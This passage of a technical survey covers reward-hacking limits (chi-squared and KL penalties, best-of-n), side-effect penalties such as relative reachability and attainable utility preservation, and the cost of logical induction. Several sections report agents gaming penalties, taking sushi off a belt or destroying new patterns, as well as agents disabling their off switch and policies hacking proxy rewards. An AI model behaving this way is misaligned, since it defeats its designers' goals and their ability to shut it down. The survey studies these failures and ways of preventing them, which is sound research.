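The chi-squared divergence penalizes large changes much more heavily than KL divergence does. It is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-16, the chi-squared divergence is at most about 7.3. The next table sets three limits at the level of best-of-16 and shows the highest probability each would allow for an output that started at one in a million.

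| Limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| No output more than 16 times as likely | 0.0016% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 7.3 | 0.27% |
| KL divergence of 1.84 | 16.5% |

A chi-squared limit is therefore a compromise. It still allows the output to become about 2,700 times as likely, compared with 165,000 times under a KL-divergence limit.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this measure to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy. If both gains are measured in standard deviations, then

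gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy must gain at least 0.375 in true reward. If it gains less than 0.6 on the proxy, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The theorem's limit applies to changes in how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, because small changes in individual actions can add up. In one test, a policy controls insulin doses under a proxy reward that prioritizes saving money. Giving slightly less insulin each time eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, limiting changes in states is equivalent to limiting changes in actions.

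A program can't usually calculate how often a policy will visit each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on states and actions |
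|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The chi-squared limit did best in every row. Its advantage was large for glucose control and the tomatoes, but for the language model it was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each limit by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally couldn't do.

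*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on the same assumption by training the policy against the worst reward function that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The paper derives a formula for that worst case, so the method doesn't have to search through every possible reward function. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46.

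On the same five tasks, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and earned competitive true rewards. They also found that some policies trained with the earlier method did things the base policy never does. The chi-squared penalty for such actions is infinite in theory, but the second network hadn't learned enough to detect them. Training that network for longer helped. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it can't return anything the base model doesn't produce.

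### Doubting unusual answers

Limits on a whole distribution apply equally to all unusual outputs, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower each answer's score by an estimate of its unreliability. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction error is large, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error.

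The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to n = 512 samples per question. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
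| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. So part of the benefit came from relying less on a poor reward model, and the penalty might help less with a better one. The method still chooses among n samples, so the cap for best-of-n still applies.

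### Where these methods came from

Taylor's quantilizer dates from 2015, before the first well-known uses of best-of-n with language models. But the later papers trace best-of-n to 2020 work on summarizing text by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, and to WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions by searching the web. That work aimed to use a reward model to get better answers, and best-of-n imposes the likelihood cap regardless of the aim.

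The KL penalty has a separate history, which Kwa and colleagues trace to reinforcement learning methods from 2015 onward. Those methods kept each new policy close to the one that had collected the data so that estimates of its actions stayed reliable. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty when training language models from human preferences, and adjusted its strength to keep the divergence near a target. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Stiennon's group with proposing the penalty as a defense against reward hacking.

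The citations give little evidence that quantilizers influenced this work. Kwa and colleagues don't cite them, even though one of their theorems applies directly to quantilizers. Neither do Gui and colleagues, and Khalaf and colleagues don't mention them in their review of earlier methods. Laidlaw and colleagues cite them only in a list of alternative approaches. *MONA* (2025), on preventing multi-step reward hacking, also cites Taylor's paper. Quantilizers could still have influenced the work through conversations or blog posts, but the simplest explanation is that engineers found similar mathematics while solving different problems.

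## How were penalties on side effects made cheap enough to compute?

An agent with an impact penalty can consider any action, unlike a quantilizer, which needs a trusted source of actions to choose from. The penalty is meant to spare designers from listing everything the agent must leave alone. For example, someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room shouldn't have to mention the vase in its path.

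### The ideal of low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an agent that maximizes

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. Because u has an upper limit and R has none, the agent can't make up for an enormous impact by doing the task extremely well.

To define the penalty R, Armstrong and Levinstein compare two possible worlds. In one, a signal travels down a wire and switches the AI on. In the other, random noise blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The two futures would differ at the level of atoms in any case, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each one with a long list of measurable facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of facts is with the AI on and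 with it off, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities. Taking over the world would disturb many of these facts whatever method the AI used, so designers wouldn't have to predict the method.

Armstrong and Levinstein expect the list to need millions or even billions of variables. A billion yes-or-no variables have 2^1,000,000,000 combinations, a number with about 300 million digits, so no computer could go through them all. Armstrong and Levinstein also sketch a measure of how much switching on the AI changes the expected success of each goal in a large set of possible goals. The methods that researchers later managed to run are closer to this measure.

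### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, ask a much simpler question: which states can the agent still get to? Their penalty compares the agent's current state with a baseline state:

penalty = the average, over all states s, of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

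A state's reachability is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor and n is the number of steps in the shortest route to the state, or 0 if there is no route. With γ = 1, every state that can be reached has a reachability of 1, however long the route.

Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with two vases, each of which is intact or broken. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and at first the robot can reach all of them. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only 10, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only 5, and the penalty is 0.75. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the robot can get back to its starting state, would be at its maximum of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the robot would have no reason to spare the second.

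The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, because the world also changes without it. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent receives a penalty. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

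The baseline can instead be the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. This inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to take the sushi, but it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In a second grid, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so with γ below 1, the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact, because states with a broken vase take longer to reach than from the baseline. To avoid further penalties, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

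*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) fixed this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase dropped from a tall building, the program also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline when they revised their paper, and with it their agents avoided all of these failures.

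The average over all states takes the most computation. The program stores the reachability of every state from every other state, so 1,000 states require a million entries and a million states require a trillion. Each newly discovered move can also open routes between many other pairs of states, whose entries the program then has to update. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the exact method isn't tractable beyond gridworlds, the small tiled environments in their tests. They suggested using a set of representative states instead.

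### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a short list of auxiliary rewards. These are extra reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue. For each one, it learns Q-values, which estimate how much of that reward it could collect if it tried. An action has a large impact if it changes these values a lot compared with doing nothing. This method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP), and its formula is

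R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the sums run over the auxiliary rewards. The division turns the change into a fraction, so the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, which is worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and λ is 2.

| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary value | Change | Score |
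|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the quick route | 1.0 | 7 | 30% | 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Take the careful route | 0.8 | 9.5 | 5% | 0.8 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The agent takes the careful route. It would take the quick one if λ were below 0.8, and it would do nothing if λ were above 16.

Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward for every state. Using only a few auxiliary rewards takes much less computation. With a million states, five actions and five auxiliary rewards, the program learns 25 million auxiliary Q-values instead of a trillion reachability entries.

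Turner and colleagues needed only five auxiliary rewards, chosen at random, in a grid where the agent could push a crate into a corner for good. They attribute this to a close link between the ability to achieve one goal and the ability to achieve others. A stuck crate gets in the way of many goals, including ones nobody has listed.

AUP penalizes gains in auxiliary value as well as losses. The penalty on gains matters when the agent is about to be shut down. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that gets shut down, so a penalty only on losses would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

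Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping the crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
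| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability did worse here because it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The advantage of auxiliary rewards is therefore mainly that they require less computation.

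The version that passed every test used a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead. In the off-switch example, suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on forever has a value of 250. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so doing nothing has a value of 249. Disabling the switch immediately changes the value by only 1, even though a shutdown would reduce it by 250. Looking further ahead helped because it reveals the full difference, but a perfect model is rarely available outside a gridworld.

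### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, where a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbors, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. Fragile green patterns don't affect its score, but the researchers measure how much it disturbs them.

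Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. When the agent had to remove red patterns from an otherwise static grid, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced the damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 out of a maximum of 1. The share of the task completed fell from 76 to 70 percent.

The same penalty backfired in levels with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. A penalty of 0.5 increased the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09, about what chance produces, to 0.91. Agents destroyed the new patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state, much as the earlier agents had taken the sushi. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 to 7 percent without making the agent any safer.

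Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to SafeLife. The game has billions of states, so giving each one a random reward would have made the Q-values extremely hard to learn. They used a single learned auxiliary reward instead:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each image into one number, from which it tries to reconstruct the image.
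3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and a second network spends a million steps learning its Q-values.
4. The agent trains on the game itself for 3.9 million steps. Its penalty is λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|, and λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

This version drops the division from the 2019 formula, so the weights in the two papers aren't comparable. It also doesn't need a simulator, because the second network estimates the value of doing nothing as it does for any other action.

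The main comparison was with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method from the Minecraft experiments, trained without a penalty. Turner and colleagues also tested a version of the simple penalty on changed cells.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Simple penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
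| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

DQN, another standard method without a penalty, earned more reward than AUP on the first task but did very badly near spawners. A random auxiliary reward made without the autoencoder helped near spawners but only slightly reduced side effects on the other tasks.

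AUP took 8 GPU-hours per trial, compared with 6 for PPO. This is a modest increase, given that AUP's predecessor could not be used beyond gridworlds.

One reason AUP earned more than the simple penalty is that it only lightly penalizes changes the agent can easily reverse. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on this penalty. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.97, the auxiliary values of two states differ by at most 4.7 if the agent can move between them in five steps, compared with up to 33 if there is no route between them. The agent can therefore push a crate aside with little penalty, as long as it could push the crate back.

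The results are less secure than they look in the table. The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, and the results varied with the levels. On the first task, AUP had 28 percent of PPO's side effects in one set of runs but just over half in another. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. AUP also learned the first task faster than PPO once the penalty began, so the penalty may have been helping for reasons unrelated to side effects.

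### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same place. For example, if an agent breaks a vase, nobody can put flowers in it later. The paper's agent earns a bonus for future tasks that it could still complete, where each task is to reach a randomly chosen state. If a task would take n steps, its bonus is γⁿ.

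On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take the sushi, since some future tasks involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent, which starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing. A task counts as complete only when both agents have reached the goal, so the bonus depends on the slower agent.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task involving the vase would take the second agent five steps. The real agent gets a reward of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if it could do the task in five steps or fewer, and nothing if it has broken the vase. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can't complete any task that needs the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

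When actions have predictable results, this bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent never gains from interfering. The main change is in the computation, which averages over a sample of 10 tasks instead of all of them and can use a single neural network to estimate the value of any task from the current state and the goal.

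The method was tested on the sushi grid, a vase, a box that could get stuck in a corner, and puzzles with two or three boxes. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
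| Future tasks, no second agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The network made it possible to run the largest puzzle, but it was less reliable, preventing 88 percent of the side effects with the vase and 65 percent with three boxes. Even the largest puzzle is tiny compared with SafeLife.

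### Is doing nothing a good baseline?

All these methods assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard of comparison. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that for an agent driving on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash, so even reckless driving may look harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues similarly noted in 2018 that if the car would crash anyway, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it. Designers could use a better default, such as following the road, but they would have to work one out for each kind of task.

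Offsetting is also harder to handle than it seems from the conveyor belt example, because an agent should sometimes undo what it has done. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in a simulation where the agent then does nothing. From that point the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, but also led the other agent to put its vase back on the belt.

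Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task would also have a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

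### Does the penalty prevent useful change?

People usually want an AI system to change something, but a general penalty applies to cures as well as disasters. Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that an agent with a strict penalty might do nothing, because even the news that an AI had done something impressive might affect economic policy and the future of AI.

One proposed solution uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each is designed to optimize only for cases in which the other is switched off. In those cases the laser would miss, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Since both are actually on, the laser hits. This works only if neither AI can discover that the other is on.

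Another difficulty is that small actions can have large, unpredictable consequences. Walking across a room may eventually change the weather. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that predicts better would foresee more of these consequences and receive larger penalties for ordinary actions, pushing it towards doing nothing. AUP's success in SafeLife is somewhat reassuring, because small changes there can also spread chaotically. But the agent measured its impact with a single number, which may have hidden many of the consequences that a more capable agent would notice.

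The penalty may also protect the wrong thing. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both AUP and future tasks preserve the agent's own options. A robot that locks people in a room and keeps the key reduces their options but hardly changes its own.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) connects side effects to assistance games in which the human reveals the goal only after the agent has been acting for a while. Until then, the agent should stay able to do well at many plausible goals. This gives a reason for preserving options, but Turner doesn't claim to have a reliable way of preventing agents from seeking power.

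### How large should the penalty be?

A natural approach is to start with a penalty so large that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent does something useful. In 2019 Turner and colleagues suggested that this could lower the risk of using an agent that isn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

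Suppose the careful route in the earlier example now earns only 0.2 and reduces the auxiliary value by 10 percent, while the quick route still earns 1.0 and reduces it by 30 percent. The careful route beats doing nothing only if λ is below 2, and beats the quick route only if λ is above 4, so no weight makes the agent choose it. As the designer lowers λ, the agent does nothing until λ falls below 3.3, and then it takes the quick route.

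Agents were also sensitive to this setting in experiments. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all auxiliary value, so the agent scored 1 − λ for succeeding. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. In SafeLife, a maximum weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and larger values eventually stopped it from moving.

For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight that gave the best true performance, which designers usually can't measure. For the future-task method, they used the largest weight at which the agent still completed its task. That rule doesn't require knowledge of the side effects, but in the example above it would lead the agent to take the quick route.

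### Uses with language models

Later papers have reused parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in its penalty for side effects. The clearest reuse with language-model agents is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the Q-values with more general scores and adjusts the penalty's weight during use.

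Much of the other work on harmful actions by these agents relies on rules instead of a general measure of impact. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a software tool as read-only or destructive, and systems that block hard-to-reverse actions. Developers also train models to avoid destructive actions.

In *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a reinforcement learning agent earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty whenever a program detects a forbidden action, such as deleting a database. On a set of command-line tasks, the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The success rate was about 10 percent with the penalty and 12 percent without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because the model rarely solved these tasks either way, the test is weak evidence about whether the penalty would lower a more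 capable agent's success rate.

When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task, the agent learned to do nothing, much like the SafeLife agents whose penalty was too large. But their method avoids the part of an impact penalty that takes the most computation, which is estimating what the world would have been like if the agent had done nothing. A program can recognize a command that deletes a database without that estimate. The drawback is that someone has to think of each forbidden action in advance, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

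## Why has logical induction no practical algorithm?

Logical induction is the only one of the four proposals about an agent's beliefs rather than its actions. Researchers at MIRI wanted a model of an agent that reasons about computer programs, including itself, without having time to run them. Such an agent needs to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

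Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about the result of a long calculation. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, although nobody has calculated it.

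### What any computable system must give up

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how close a program can come to ideal probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. They require every theorem to have probability 1. They also require that if the axioms rule out two claims both being true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

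No program can calculate probabilities that meet both demands. If one could, it could go through every sentence of arithmetic in turn and accept either the sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program could find it by calculating the probabilities more and more precisely. The program would then answer every question in arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows no program can do.

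For each sentence, a program can at best produce a series of guesses that approaches an ideal probability, with no indication of how close the latest guess is. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless in practice.

Logical induction works within this restriction. Its probabilities can be inconsistent on any given day, and only the values they approach have to meet both demands. It also adds a requirement on how the probabilities improve as they approach those values.

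Logical induction also gives up a more intuitive property, that a reasoner who sees a rule hold in case after case should approach certainty that it always holds. Mercier and colleagues show that ideal probabilities with this property would have to be 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one, which is even further from being computable. So if a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain that the program won't stop. It does learn not to expect the program to stop within any particular number of steps that a computer could work out in advance.

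### Prices and traders

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. In each round of calculation, called a day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

Suppose a claim and its negation each have a price of $0.60. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20. Exactly one of the claim and its negation is true, so the trader pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.20. If both prices were $0.40, the trader could make the same profit by buying both shares. Either way, the trader profits without knowing whether the claim is true or what it is about.

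A theorem prover keeps producing new proofs. On any day, the value of a trader's shares depends on which unsettled sentences turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if the highest possible value grows without limit over time while the lowest never falls below some fixed loss.

For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and the prover publishes a proof on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day could be down $4.50 on day 9. The trader is up $5 on day 10 and gains another $0.50 every day after that. A trader who makes money only by taking larger and larger risks doesn't count as exploiting the market.

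The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Strategies must also respond to prices without sudden jumps. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below $0.50. If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and worth buying. Otherwise, it is false and worth selling. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50 would profit whatever the price was. A trader whose orders change smoothly must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can set that price. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach $0.50.

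### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed properties that philosophers and computer scientists had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them: a program can calculate the prices, and efficient traders can't exploit those prices. Ten more properties on the list follow from these two. The proofs usually describe a trader who would grow rich if the property failed.

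The simplest case is that every price eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices are also consistent, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly profit from the inconsistency, as in the example with a claim and its negation.

These two properties alone aren't very impressive, because a program could price every sentence at 0, raise the price to 1 when it finds a proof, and eventually price every theorem correctly. Logical inductors also learn to recognize patterns before the proofs are found.

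Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to check its output for the input n is to run it, which takes until day 2ⁿ. A logical inductor still learns to assign, by day n, a probability near 1 to the output being 0, 1 or 2. If a share that pays $1 when the output is 0, 1 or 2 kept dropping below $0.90, a trader could buy one each time, wait for the program to finish and make at least $0.10.

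When there is no pattern to find, a logical inductor learns the right frequency. For example, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the probability the inductor assigns to the nth digit being a 7 approaches 10 percent.

The property most relevant to an agent that reasons about itself is a form of self-trust. If a logical inductor learns that it will later consider a claim more than 95 percent likely, it already considers the claim about 95 percent likely or more, with small exceptions for paradoxical sentences. Formal logic can't provide a comparable guarantee, since Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

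### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a program that produces such prices. It has four steps:

1. List the traders. The program goes through every pairing of a computer program with a polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid strategy within its limit, that trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and the kth one joins the market on day k.
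2. Limit their budgets. Each trader is split into copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The program scales down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget, whichever unsettled sentences turn out to be true.
3. Combine them into one trader. The program adds up all the trades, giving the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b).
4. Search for prices. On day n, the program looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

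Suitable prices always exist. A rule can raise the price of everything the combined trader buys and lower the price of everything it sells, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trades change smoothly with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit.

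The daily limits of $0.50, $0.25, $0.125 and so on add up to $1, so the combined trader never gains more than that. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would also make unlimited profit, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. Bad traders couldn't cancel this out, because the budgets limit the total losses of all the copies to $2.

A small example shows how the market learns. Trader 1 values a share at $0.80 and trader 2 at $0.30. Each trader's order is the difference between its estimate and the price, so at $0.60 trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.3. Trader 1's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and trader 2's have 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel at a price of about $0.63, which is closer to trader 1's estimate.

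Suppose trader 1 keeps buying shares in similar claims that turn out to be false. Once it has lost $10, its copies with budgets of up to $10 have stopped trading, and the remaining copies together have about a thousandth of trader 1's original weight. The price for the next such claim is then close to trader 2's estimate of $0.30.

### Where the time goes

The last step is extremely slow because the program tries one list of prices after another. For each list, it checks the combined trader's gain under every way of labeling the sentences true or false. Suppose three decimal places are precise enough, so that each price has 1,001 possible values, and a computer makes a billion checks per second. The table gives the time needed to try every list for a single day's prices.

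| Sentences | Lists of prices | Ways to label them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 4 | 4 milliseconds |
| 3 | 1 billion | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4.5 hours |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 | 1 year |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 64 | 2,000 years |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 1,024 | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

The search also gets harder every day, because the permitted gain halves and the prices need to be about twice as precise. With six sentences, that multiplies the number of lists by 64.

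Budgeting takes a lot of computation for a similar reason. To make sure that a copy can't overspend, the program has to check every combination of true and false sentences that fits the proofs so far. With 30 sentences, there can be about a billion combinations.

Listing the traders takes little time on any one day, but some traders join the market only after a long delay. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a trader with a 200-bit program may be around position 2²⁰⁰. It would then join the market around day 2²⁰⁰, with a weight far too small to affect prices noticeably.

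The algorithm does run on very small problems. In a worked example for a public Python version, a trader buys shares in "Socrates is a man" whenever the price is below $0.80, and the program finds a price at which the trader buys nothing. But users have to supply the traders, because working through all possible programs would make even small tests impractical. The budgeting code also copies each trader's formula, and the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of sentences. The price search then has to evaluate the enlarged formula for every set of prices it tries.

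### Why there is no deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the possible prices. They expect logical inductors in general to have a trade-off, where calculating more each day may reduce the number of days needed to reach good prices. They leave measuring this trade-off to later research.

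"Logical Induction" proves that no program can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to settle near $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and give a day after which its price will stay above $0.99 if the sentence is a theorem, and could do the same for $0.999 and every higher threshold below $1. Running two searches at once would then determine whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do in general. One search would look for a proof. The other would calculate prices after each deadline and stop if one fell below its threshold, which would show that the sentence is not a theorem.

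If the sentence is a theorem, the first search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so it eventually misses a deadline. One of the searches therefore always ends with the right answer. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can supply the deadlines.

This result rules out only a single method that works for every theorem, so deadlines might still exist for particular kinds of sentences, but the construction gives only very late ones. Suppose the 20th trader on the list sells a claim and its negation every day, making $0.20 a day without risk. Its weight is about one in a million. The combined trader can't gain more than $1 and the other traders can't lose more than $2, so this trader's weighted profit can't exceed $3. Its actual profit could therefore reach about $3.1 million, which would take nearly 16 million days. For the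 100th trader, the profit limit is about 4 × 10³⁰ dollars.

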